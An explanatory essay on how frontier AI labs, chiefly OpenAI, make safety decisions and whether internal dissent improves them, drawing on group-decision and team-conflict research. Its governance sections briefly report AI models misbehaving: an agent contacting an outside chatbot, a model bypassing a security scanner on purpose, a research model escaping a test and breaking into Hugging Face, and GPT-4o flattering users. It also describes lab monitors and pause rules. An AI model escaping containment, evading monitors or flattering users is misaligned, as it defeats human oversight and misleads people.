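# Does internal disagreement inside a frontier AI lab make its safety decisions better?

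## How are safety decisions made in a frontier AI lab, and who disagrees about them?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and Meta and xAI compete with them. For each new model, a lab must make safety decisions, which are choices about the harm the model might do, such as whether to continue training it, how thoroughly to test it, who can use it, and when to pause.

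People inside frontier AI labs disagree about safety decisions, sometimes bitterly. For example, one engineer may think a model needs another month of testing, while a colleague thinks more tests won't find anything new and a less careful rival will release first. Dissent means stating such a disagreement, whether with one decision or with the view that the majority or the leadership holds. How much good it can do depends partly on when in the process people can object and whether anyone has to answer them.

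### One model, from training to release

A lab first trains a model on a very large body of text, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the good attempts. Employees then start to use the model in their own work, and finally the company sells it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

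The testing follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for preventing severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff test models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They start with automated tests and can add slower work by human experts or outside evaluators. A model that reaches the "High" threshold significantly increases a known danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold introduces a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

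Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule that level out, based on new test results and expert assessments. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models on sale to the public.

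At OpenAI, the power to stop a training run sits fairly low in the company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), as of August automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On September 20 an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured network service. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, as 日本時事新聞 reported. This may not have broken the 30-minute rule, which covers only the highest-priority alerts. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.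 If the monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the work automatically.

At OpenAI, release decisions go through the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments. The group reads one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. Under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who decides any question on which the group has to take a position. The Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the leadership to decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

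Only the board of directors has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Ordinary employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and may report suspected violations. Objections can therefore be raised at many points, but only the chief executive and the board can change a decision in response. Appendix B gives members no way to take a minority opinion to the board after the chair has overruled them.

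These rules are changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written to satisfy Californian and European law, still refers readers to Appendix B for the details of who governs deployment. It adds a requirement to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The November document keeps the roles of the advisory group and the board committee. It also lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and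 gives the advisory group the small power of deciding when opinions differ.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 versions, the chief executive shared the final decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for making sure the company follows the policy. The two reported their conclusions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and listed three councils as examples, two inside DeepMind and one for all of Google. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these details may have changed.

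The differences matter because a named officer who shares the decision can at least refuse to sign. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three other companies, not including OpenAI or Google DeepMind, scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most of the policies lack an independent risk function, meaning staff who assess risk and report to someone other than the managers whose projects they assess. The scores cover only written commitments, though, and a company may do more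 or less than it writes down.

### Who is on which side

The usual picture of a lab sets safety, alignment and policy staff against the people responsible for products and revenue, along with some of the researchers who want to build the next model. (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.) This is partly right. Product managers answer for launch dates, while safety staff answer for what goes wrong, and precautions use up resources that both want. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and admitted that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

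But this picture is wrong in several ways. OpenAI expects research teams, among others, to pause a suspicious run, and its chief scientist helped present the tighter rules to reporters in August. Safety researchers need the strongest models for their own experiments, so a pause stops their work too. When OpenAI began moving suspended work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Safety staff also disagree among themselves. Some favour early release because they think the world should discover a model's faults while models are still weak. Others think each release speeds up a race that nobody can then slow down. And Anthropic's founders thought AI was dangerous and concluded that they should build it. A person's job title is probably a fair guide to whether they will raise an objection, but a much poorer guide to whether they privately agree with it.

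### Kinds of disagreement

Psychologists who study groups distinguish task conflict from relationship conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of a decision, such as what the evidence shows or what to do about it. Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of very capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. Relationship conflict is personal friction and distrust. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 because, it said, he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The two kinds of conflict are hard to separate in real disputes, since people who repeatedly lose the same argument tend to start doubting the winners' motives.

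A faction is a lasting group whose members take the same side across many decisions and see themselves as a side. The OpenAI employees who left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic came close to being one. Two researchers who agree about one release but oppose each other on the next are not a faction.

Organisations also try to create disagreement on purpose or provide ways to express it. A dissent channel is a formal procedure through which staff can record a disagreement and receive an answer. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy roughly fits this definition. Any employee can use it to report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework, and the company commits to tracking and investigating the report. A red team is a group that attacks a plan, system or assumption to find its faults. OpenAI now runs red teams in which its strongest models work together to try to break out of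 the company's sealed research environment. A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the preferred option, whatever they believe. For example, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group could create this role by telling a member to oppose every launch.

The last two terms, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied members of an organisation can exit, as Leike did when he resigned, or they can use voice, which means speaking up in the hope of changing the organisation, as an adviser does by recommending against a launch and staying in the job. Hirschman argued that a credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but that when leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needs. AI researchers can leave easily because they are in great demand.

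### What would count as a better decision

The obvious test of a safety decision, whether a disaster followed, is nearly useless. In an invented example, one lab's procedure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe at each release, another's carries a 1 in 500 chance, and each lab makes 100 releases. The safer lab has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe across all its releases, and the other lab has about an 82% chance. An observer who sees that a lab has had no catastrophe should therefore raise the odds that it is the safer one by only about a tenth, even though one procedure is twice as dangerous as the other. Evaluations of safety decisions therefore have to rely mostly on less direct measures.

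One measure of these decisions is the number of faults that a lab finds before release. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model employees were already using internally had bypassed a security scanner, and that its reasoning described this as the purpose of its steps. The company paused internal use and rebuilt the safeguards. Catching the fault before release counts in the procedure's favour, but a rising count may mean that staff are looking harder or that the models are getting worse. A catch is evidence for the value of dissent only if somebody pressed a doubt that others wanted to drop, so a catch by an automated monitor doesn't count.

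How often a lab reverses its decisions is another measure of their quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users, and later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Such a reversal suggests that the first decision was poor. But a lab can also reverse a decision because it has learned something new, and a lab that never reverses one may just be stubborn.

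The GPT-4o case also fits a third measure, incidents that someone had foreseen. This measure comes closest to testing whether dissent helps, because it identifies cases where a lab had the right information and didn't use it. But it is easy to abuse, because in a company with hundreds of worried employees, somebody will have predicted almost anything. A fair count needs warnings that people wrote down at the time, including all those that no incident followed. If OpenAI fulfils its duty to record the conditions under which a risk judgement would fail, that record would be a good place to start.

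All three reward caution, and a lab that released nothing would score very well on them. An assessment must therefore also count the losses from needless delay, including idle research, useful products that people did not get, and perhaps an advantage lost to a less careful competitor. It is hard to establish whether a delay was needless, since the harm it was meant to prevent did not happen. In Astra's case, the evidence came quickly. OpenAI tightened its controls in early August, when Critical capability was only a possibility, and 25 days after that first announcement it had concluded that the capability was real.

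### What outsiders get to see

Selection bias makes these measures hard to apply. Most disagreements in a lab end in a meeting, and outsiders hear of one mainly when somebody leaks it, resigns over it or loses a job, as three OpenAI safety researchers did in October 2026. If 90 of 100 disputes ended quietly and 10 ended in a rupture, and the press learned of 2 of the quiet ones and 8 of the ruptures, then 80% of the disputes outsiders could study would have ended badly, compared with 10% of all disputes. A news reader would conclude that dissent in AI labs leads to departures, almost entirely because of which disputes became public.

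The companies' own publications, by contrast, tend to show their safety procedures working. OpenAI chose to announce the Astra findings and the July pause, and both do this. Neither kind of source records objections that staff never raised. If remaining staff stay silent because they fear what happened to someone who spoke up (a chilling effect), outsiders can't distinguish their silence from agreement.

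Independent investigators can provide some of this information. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then published their own reports on the incident, as 日本時事新聞 noted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company to evaluate its models and safeguards. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees and how disputes are resolved. Official inquiries into bank failures and spacecraft accidents have gone much further, because their investigators could demand internal documents, including memos by people who had lost the argument and stayed in their jobs.

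## Does dissent make a group's decisions more accurate?

People defend disagreement in groups because someone who objects may be right or know something the others don't, and because even a mistaken objection may make the others think harder. Psychologists have tested both ideas on small groups in the laboratory since the 1980s, and management researchers have looked for the same benefits in real work teams. The laboratory results are fairly encouraging, but most of the results from real teams are not, largely because the two kinds of study measure different things.

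### Four reviewers and seven reasons

Suppose four reviewers have to decide whether to launch a model, and there are three reasons to launch and four to delay, all of equal weight. Each reviewer knows all three reasons to launch but only one reason to delay, which none of the others know. One has seen a test go badly, for example, and another has noticed that a safeguard fails in some languages. Each reviewer therefore sensibly favours launching, and if they voted now they would choose it unanimously. If they pooled what they know first, they would see that the reasons to delay outnumber the reasons to launch.

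Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group's combined information supports one option, but no member can tell this from their own share. A meeting is most worth holding in this situation, because the group could get right what every member would get wrong alone. But it is a problem for anyone who relies on dissent, because all four reviewers start out agreeing on the wrong option, each for good reasons.

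An ordinary discussion may not help them much. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular reason they know. All four reviewers know each reason to launch, so there is a 76% chance that at least one of them mentions it (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Each reason to delay has only a 30% chance of coming up, because only one reviewer knows it. On average, 2.3 reasons to launch and 1.2 reasons to delay come up, and everyone leaves more confident than before. The reasons to delay outnumber the reasons to launch, on average, only if each reviewer mentions more than about three-quarters of what they know. This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers who favour launching are just as willing to mention reasons against it.

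### The original experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four American university students acted as a political caucus and chose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each, and the remaining points were neutral. In some groups, every member read everything about all three, and 83% of these groups chose A. The other groups were given a hidden profile, in which each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the four members together held all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

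Discussion didn't correct the members' first impressions. In groups where everyone's information pointed to Candidate B, 61% of members preferred B before the meeting and 75% did afterwards. Members spent much of the meeting telling each other what they already knew. They remembered more of the winner's good points after it than before, although most of them had read those points beforehand.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the case for A, and in some groups they distributed the facts so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose facts all favoured B, a difference small enough to be chance. Seven groups in all chose A despite the scattered information, and each had started with at least two members who already favoured it. Disagreement itself did not help in this experiment, but having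 members who were already right did.

### What happened when the dissenter was also wrong

The effect of disagreement is hard to isolate because a group with more varied opinions is also more likely to include someone who is right. In an experiment that Brodbeck and colleagues published in 2002, groups of three chose among three options, so if all three members disagreed, one of them had to favour the best option. Half of the groups in full disagreement chose it, while none of the unanimous groups did, but the experiment could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a correct member.

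Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, solved this by giving three people four options, so that all three could disagree and all be wrong. They asked 447 students, in groups of three, to hire a long-distance pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the other three candidates each had four good and six bad. The researchers showed each student only six attributes per candidate, chosen to make C look the worst. In this partial version, C had three good attributes and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and two bad. In earlier trials, 87% of students who read the full information chose C, compared with 11% of those who read a partial version.

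The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, handed them back and privately wrote down which candidate they preferred. The experimenters then assembled most of the groups according to these preferences, so nobody had to pretend to disagree. They told each group that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best. Each group had to decide unanimously, with no time limit. If it chose correctly, its members entered a raffle for music vouchers. Faulty video recordings eliminated 14 groups, leaving 135.

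| Group members before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Had all read the full information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

A dissenter who was right helped a great deal, as expected. More surprisingly, groups that disagreed at the start but had no member who favoured Candidate C still chose C 26% of the time, almost four times as often as groups that began in agreement.

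Groups that disagreed seem to have done better mainly because they talked for longer, which brought out more of the case for C. Groups with any kind of disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of their facts, while groups without it talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one unanimous group, the members named their preferred candidate, saw that they agreed and finished without exchanging any facts. Disagreement also made the discussion slightly less biased towards facts that everyone knew or that suited the speaker, but this had less effect on the results. Groups in which one person disagreed with two others did about as well as groups in which all three disagreed (44% and 43%).

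However, the comparison between 7% and 26% is based on few groups. If one more of the unanimous groups had chosen C, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The 62% may also be a little too high, because the experimenters couldn't randomly assign students to favour C. Students who saw C's merits from partial information may have been better at weighing evidence. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that Stasser and Titus, who found no benefit, tried to create disagreement indirectly, by handing out different facts, and that this worked poorly. This is a reasonable explanation for the earlier result, but the evidence is still one fairly small positive result and one small negative one.

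Even taken at face value, disagreement was a weak remedy when nobody was right, since 74% of those groups still chose the wrong pilot. When every member had all the facts, every group chose the right one. This suggests that a lab whose reviewers hold separate findings should try to share them all with every reviewer before the meeting. Dissent is more useful for bringing out facts that nobody thought to write down.

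### Disagreement in real work teams

By the late 1990s, many management researchers believed that task conflict helped teams and relationship conflict harmed them. Karen Jehn's studies of work groups had made the distinction popular, and textbooks were teaching it. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) tested this belief with a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 30 studies. In most of them, researchers had asked team members how often people in their group disagreed about the work, or how much anger and friction there was, and had compared the answers with the team's performance.

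Teams that reported more disagreement about the work (task conflict) tended to perform worse, and so did teams that reported more personal friction (relationship conflict). The correlations with performance were −0.23 and −0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. This seemed to overturn the case for conflict, which depended on the two kinds having opposite effects. Jehn had also argued that task conflict should help most with complex work that has no standard solution, but its correlation with performance was −0.20 for decision-making teams and −0.26 for project teams, and close to zero only for production teams. De Dreu and Weingart suggested that a little conflict stimulates thinking, while more of it uses up the attention that a difficult task needs.

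A correlation of −0.23 is weak, though, since it means that differences in task conflict account for only about 5% of the differences in performance. The studies also couldn't show whether the conflict or the poor performance came first. A failing team has more to argue about, and De Dreu and Weingart themselves thought that poor performance was probably causing some of the conflict.

Later meta-analyses included many more studies. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013) presents one covering 116 studies and 8,880 groups, which de Wit had published with Greer and Jehn in 2012. Relationship conflict still correlated negatively with group performance (−0.16), but the correlation for task conflict had shrunk to −0.01. This correlation was higher among top management teams (0.09) than among teams lower down (−0.21). It was also higher when researchers measured decision quality or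 financial results instead of overall performance. O'Neill and colleagues searched the literature more narrowly for their 2013 meta-analysis and also found that the effects varied a great deal between settings.

*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, is the largest meta-analysis so far, covering 268 separate samples of teams from a search for studies up to January 2023. It found that task conflict had a correlation of −0.09 with team performance, and relationship conflict −0.28. The correlations were even more negative for disputes about who should do what and for struggles over status. But the correlation for task conflict varies widely. Yuan and colleagues estimate that its true value lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings, so disagreement about the work clearly hurts some teams and probably helps others.

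Some of the conditions that earlier researchers had identified did not hold up. The advantage of top management teams was no longer distinguishable from chance. Production teams, which had seemed almost unaffected by task conflict in 2003, now seemed to be harmed by it most. One condition did hold up from De Dreu and Weingart through de Wit to Yuan and colleagues. Task conflict did the most damage in studies where it was closely tied to relationship conflict, meaning that the teams that argued about the work were also the teams whose members disliked each other. In the data that Yuan and colleagues collected, the predicted correlation between task conflict and performance is about 0.07 (effectively zero) when the two kinds of conflict are unrelated, and it falls to −0.25 when the correlation between them is 0.8.

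Trust is probably part of the explanation. De Dreu and Weingart cite research showing that the two kinds of conflict are less closely linked in teams whose members trust each other, perhaps because they don't take a colleague's objection as an attack. Lasting factions may well strengthen the link, since the same people keep opposing each other.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The experiments and the surveys contradict each other less than they first appear to. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured whether people preferred different options before they met, while the surveys measured whether people felt that their team had a lot of conflict. A team whose members start with different views, talk for an extra ten minutes and settle the matter might report hardly any conflict.

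The wording of the questionnaires supports the same conclusion. Most studies used Jehn's questions, which ask about disagreement and conflict. Studies that used a newer questionnaire, which asks about debates and discussions, found a correlation with performance that was 0.29 higher, enough to make it positive. This difference faded when Yuan and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, so it may not be real. But people may call an argument a "debate" when it went well and a "conflict" when it didn't. If so, the surveys partly measure how the argument turned out.

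When researchers measured conflict first and performance later, the correlation between task conflict and performance was only −0.03. It was considerably more negative when they measured both at once, or when team members rated their own performance. Some of the apparent harm may therefore come from unhappy team members answering every question more negatively.

The larger problem is that very few of these studies looked at accuracy. Most measured general effectiveness, student grades or innovation. Yuan and colleagues found only eight samples, covering 528 teams, that related task conflict to the quality of a team's decisions. The average correlation was 0.19, but the margin of error runs from −0.29 to 0.67, or from moderate harm to a very large benefit. The overall correlation of −0.09 mostly reflects outcomes other than decision quality, so it is weak evidence that dissent makes decisions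 worse.

### From student groups to a launch decision

That leaves the experiments as the best evidence on accuracy, but a launch decision differs from them in several ways. Most obviously, the experimenters knew the right answer. By the "best" candidate, Stasser and Titus meant only the one that most of the available information supported. Reviewers at a lab can't simply count reasons, because one finding, such as evidence that the model can break out of its test environment, may outweigh every argument for launching. A reviewer who knows of such a finding needs only to mention it. If nobody in the company has discovered the decisive fact, discussion won't reveal it.

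Two reviewers at a lab can read the same test results and agree on the chance of harm, yet disagree about whether that chance is worth taking. Pooling information won't settle this kind of disagreement, and the pilot experiment provides little evidence about it.

Whether people believe there is a right answer may also matter. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, suggested that groups are less likely to overlook facts known to only one member if they think the correct answer can be demonstrated. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students that one candidate was clearly the best. Nobody can tell a launch committee that one option is clearly the best, so its members have less reason to keep searching once they roughly agree.

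A lab has an advantage over groups of students in pooling information that only some members hold. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member had clues that the others lacked, groups that included acquaintances did better, because they pooled their information while strangers only combined their opinions. People who review models together every few weeks are more like the groups that included acquaintances.

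Deadlines are more worrying, because disagreement helped the students mainly by making them talk about 70% longer. They had as much time as they wanted, and the few groups that hadn't decided after 45 minutes got a polite reminder. A launch date that cuts the discussion short removes the extra talk that made disagreement useful. A rule about what happens when time runs out can make up for some of this. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms, for example, the teams should pause if someone has doubts that the others can't dispel in time, so the person with doubts doesn't have to win the argument.

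The students also had to agree unanimously, so a single dissenter could prolong the discussion by holding out. Few people in a company have that power. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can overrule its members, so a dissenter there can ask for more discussion but can't require it. A lone dissenter in a lab can therefore probably achieve less than one in the experiment, unless the person in charge chooses to listen.

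Finally, the students shared a goal, winning a raffle ticket, and risked nothing by disagreeing with two strangers about an imaginary pilot. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that members of real groups often have competitive incentives. Students who failed to mention a fact had usually forgotten it or thought it unimportant, but a manager whose promotion depends on a launch may keep a bad test result quiet on purpose, and a junior researcher may keep quiet because the manager is in the room. The meeting then looks just like one of the unanimous groups, which found the right answer 7% of the time.

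Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting every student's preference in writing before any student had heard another's. A lab could do the same with very little effort by asking each reviewer for a written recommendation, with reasons, before the launch meeting.

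## What changes when disagreement hardens into factions?

The students in the pilot experiment met only once to argue about an imaginary candidate, whereas people in a lab review model after model with the same colleagues. After a few reviews, they may know who will object before anyone has read the test results, and by then the group may have split into factions.

Factions can make majority votes less accurate. Suppose nine reviewers each have a 70% chance of making the right call about a launch, and the majority decides. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If five of them always vote with the leader of their camp, the committee will be right only 70% of the time, because that leader makes every decision. If the other four also vote as a bloc, and the two leaders judge independently, the committee will split five to four on 42% of launches, which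 an outsider could easily mistake for healthy debate. Real reviewers read the same test reports, so they are never fully independent, and the true loss of accuracy is smaller.

### How a group acquires a faultline

In 1998 the management researchers Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the term "faultline" for a line along which a group might split because several differences between its members coincide. Suppose a lab has four reviewers. Two work in safety and two in product, two came from academia and two from start-ups, and two belong to a social circle that has worried about AI for years. If the two safety reviewers are also the two from academia and the two in the circle, the group has a very strong faultline.

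Another lab could have the same mix without the faultline. One of its safety reviewers is an academic from the circle, and the other came from a start-up and is outside it. On the product side, the academic is outside the circle and the person from a start-up is in it. Any two of these four people have exactly one thing in common. A standard way to measure a faultline is to try every split of the group into two and calculate how much of the variation between members lies between the subgroups. The highest share is 100% in the first lab and 33% in the second, although both labs have the same number of academics, safety staff and so on.

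A lab could easily end up like the first one without anyone intending it. People who worry about AI risk apply for safety jobs and recommend their friends, while product managers tend to hire people who have launched products before. Beliefs about AI risk then become a fourth difference that coincides with the other three. Daily work may push those beliefs further apart, since safety staff study a model's failures while product staff hear from customers it has helped.

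### When a faultline does harm

Many groups with a strong faultline never split. *The faultline activation process and the effects of activated faultlines* distinguishes dormant faultlines, where members don't perceive subgroups, from active ones, where they do. It proposes that members' sense of what they are entitled to can activate a dormant faultline. In a lab, a quarrel over which team deserves scarce computing time seems a likely trigger.

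Readers looking up how much damage faultlines do will probably find *Demographic Faultlines*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Thatcher and Patel. Nobody should rely on its effect sizes, because Thatcher and Patel retracted it after finding errors that they believed might affect its conclusions, as Retraction Watch reported in *Doing the right thing*.

The same two researchers and two colleagues later published a new meta-analysis of 168 studies and 24,953 teams (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*, 2024). Teams with stronger dormant faultlines had more conflict, but dormant faultlines were not directly linked to worse performance. They did harm when they were activated, meaning that members began to see their team as divided. After controlling for activation, Thatcher and colleagues found that teams with faultlines exchanged and worked through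 more of their information. That fits the pilot experiment, where the students disagreed but had no reason to regard each other as opponents.

Zhang and Chen (2023), in *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance through Subgroup Formation*, used 96 studies to estimate each step from a faultline to poor performance. They separated visible differences, such as age and profession, from deeper differences in beliefs, values and personality. Faultlines based on deeper differences had a correlation of 0.49 with members perceiving subgroups, compared with 0.13 for visible differences. Perceiving subgroups had a correlation of −0.32 with how well the team worked together, which had a correlation of 0.33 with performance. Multiplying the three correlations gives an effect of only about −0.05 for faultlines based on deeper differences and about −0.01 for those based on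 visible ones.

The figure of 0.49 should worry a lab divided over AI risk, but it comes from only three studies and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.83. Thatcher and colleagues found that demographic faultlines became active more readily than others, which seems to point the other way, so it is unclear whether beliefs divide a team more than age or profession does. Team members also rated both the subgroups and the quality of the teamwork themselves, which may exaggerate the link between the two, as in the surveys of team conflict.

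Zhang and Chen also found that faultlines based on beliefs and personality had a correlation of 0.08 with performance in teams that lasted less than a year and −0.13 in teams that lasted longer. The difference between these figures is statistically significant, although neither figure is distinguishable from zero. This is a modest argument for changing the membership of a review group regularly, as OpenAI could do when the one-year terms on its Safety Advisory Group end. Teams also worked together better when their faultline followed education, job function or length of service, and worse when it followed things like commitment to the team's goals. A lab probably doesn't need to worry about having both engineers and policy specialists on a committee unless the engineers all want one thing and the policy specialists all want another.

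### Groups that start out divided

Some groups have factions from their first meeting. When two companies set up a joint venture, for example, each sends some of its own managers to run it. Teams that merge two companies are another example. *Factional Groups* (Li and Hambrick, 2005) defines such groups as those whose members represent a small number of outside bodies, often just two.

Li and Hambrick proposed that when a joint venture's managers from one parent company also differ a lot from the other managers in characteristics such as age, the two sides argue more about the work and become angrier with each other. As a result, they proposed, the managers stop sharing information and making decisions together, and the venture performs poorly. Data they collected on 71 joint venture management groups at two different times strongly supported this account.

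The middle step matters most for safety decisions. A group can survive a lot of argument while its members still tell each other what they know. Once they stop, the launch committee is again like the four reviewers who each held one reason to delay, except that its members are now withholding their reasons deliberately. A safety researcher who expects the product side to explain away an ambiguous test result may not share it until the evidence looks too strong to dispute. A product manager who expects every complaint to become an argument for delay may stop passing complaints on.

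Joint ventures are an extreme case, though. Their parent companies often have opposing commercial interests, while a lab's employees all work for the same company and usually own shares in it. A review committee becomes more like a joint venture if its members think their job is to defend their departments. OpenAI draws its Safety Advisory Group from several departments, which is probably safer than drawing it from two, because members can side with different colleagues on different questions.

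### Politics at the top

Factions also change how people try to win. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, defined politics as the actions, often covert, by which executives increase their power over a decision, such as forming alliances behind the scenes, lobbying colleagues in private, withholding information and controlling the agenda. Arguing openly in a meeting and sharing all the facts didn't count as politics, however fierce the argument got. They cited the Cuban missile crisis, in which American officials disagreed sharply but mostly in front of each other.

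In 1984 and 1985, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois interviewed all 52 members of the top management teams at eight microcomputer companies near San Francisco. The companies had 50 to 500 employees, and their market was changing about as unpredictably as AI is now. At each company, the researchers reconstructed a major decision from every executive's account and used a questionnaire to find out who had power and who allied with whom.

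The four highly political teams were the ones with the most powerful chief executives. At a company the researchers called First, the chairman scored 9.6 out of 10 for influence over major decisions, 3.5 points more than the next most powerful person. Alpha's chief executive also scored 9.6. Just before the annual planning conference, he alone decided whether to develop an IBM-compatible product. Everyone on the team, including him, agreed the decision was unpopular.

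Eisenhardt and Bourgeois found that executives under a dominant boss formed alliances and insurgencies, while the boss controlled and withheld information. Many scholars had expected more politics where power was evenly spread and less where one person was clearly in charge. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois concluded that conflict was necessary for politics but led to it only when power was imbalanced. Executives kept the same allies from issue to issue, often people of a similar age or with offices nearby.

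The political companies performed worse, which Eisenhardt and Bourgeois attribute to blocked information and wasted time. If they are right, giving the chief executive every final decision, as OpenAI's rules do, may encourage factions even though it prevents deadlock. But they studied only eight companies, and they used the same companies to develop their theory and to support it. Executives may also turn to scheming because their company is already failing.

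In *Does decision process matter?*, Dean and Sharfman (1996) studied part of this problem by following 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They controlled for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried out each decision. Managers who collected relevant information and analysed it carefully made more effective decisions, while those who used their power or pursued hidden aims made less effective ones.

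Dean and Sharfman's earlier study of 61 decisions, *The Relationship Between Procedural Rationality and Political Behavior in Strategic Decision-Making* (1993), treated careful analysis and politics as two separate dimensions of a decision. The same managers can commission thorough tests and then scheme over who sees the results. A lab that responds to factional fighting by ordering more evaluations may therefore get better evidence without reducing the fighting.

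Dean and Sharfman judged decisions by whether they achieved what the managers wanted. By that standard, a launch that met its revenue target and seriously hurt people could count as a success. Their result is good evidence that politics makes companies worse at reaching their own goals, but it bears on safety only if avoiding harm is one of those goals.

### Why opposing camps improved Wikipedia

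The most encouraging evidence about lasting factions comes from Wikipedia. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017; journal version 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues examined more than 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text they had contributed to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. The estimate is rough. Its correlation with party preference was 0.35 among the 28 American survey respondents who named one.

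Wikipedia articles whose editors came from both political sides got higher quality grades than those whose editors were all on one side or all moderate, even after the researchers controlled for length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. An algorithm graded the articles on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale, which doesn't directly measure accuracy. Teplitskiy told Nautilus, in *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, that a good article should be readable, comprehensive and well sourced, among other things.

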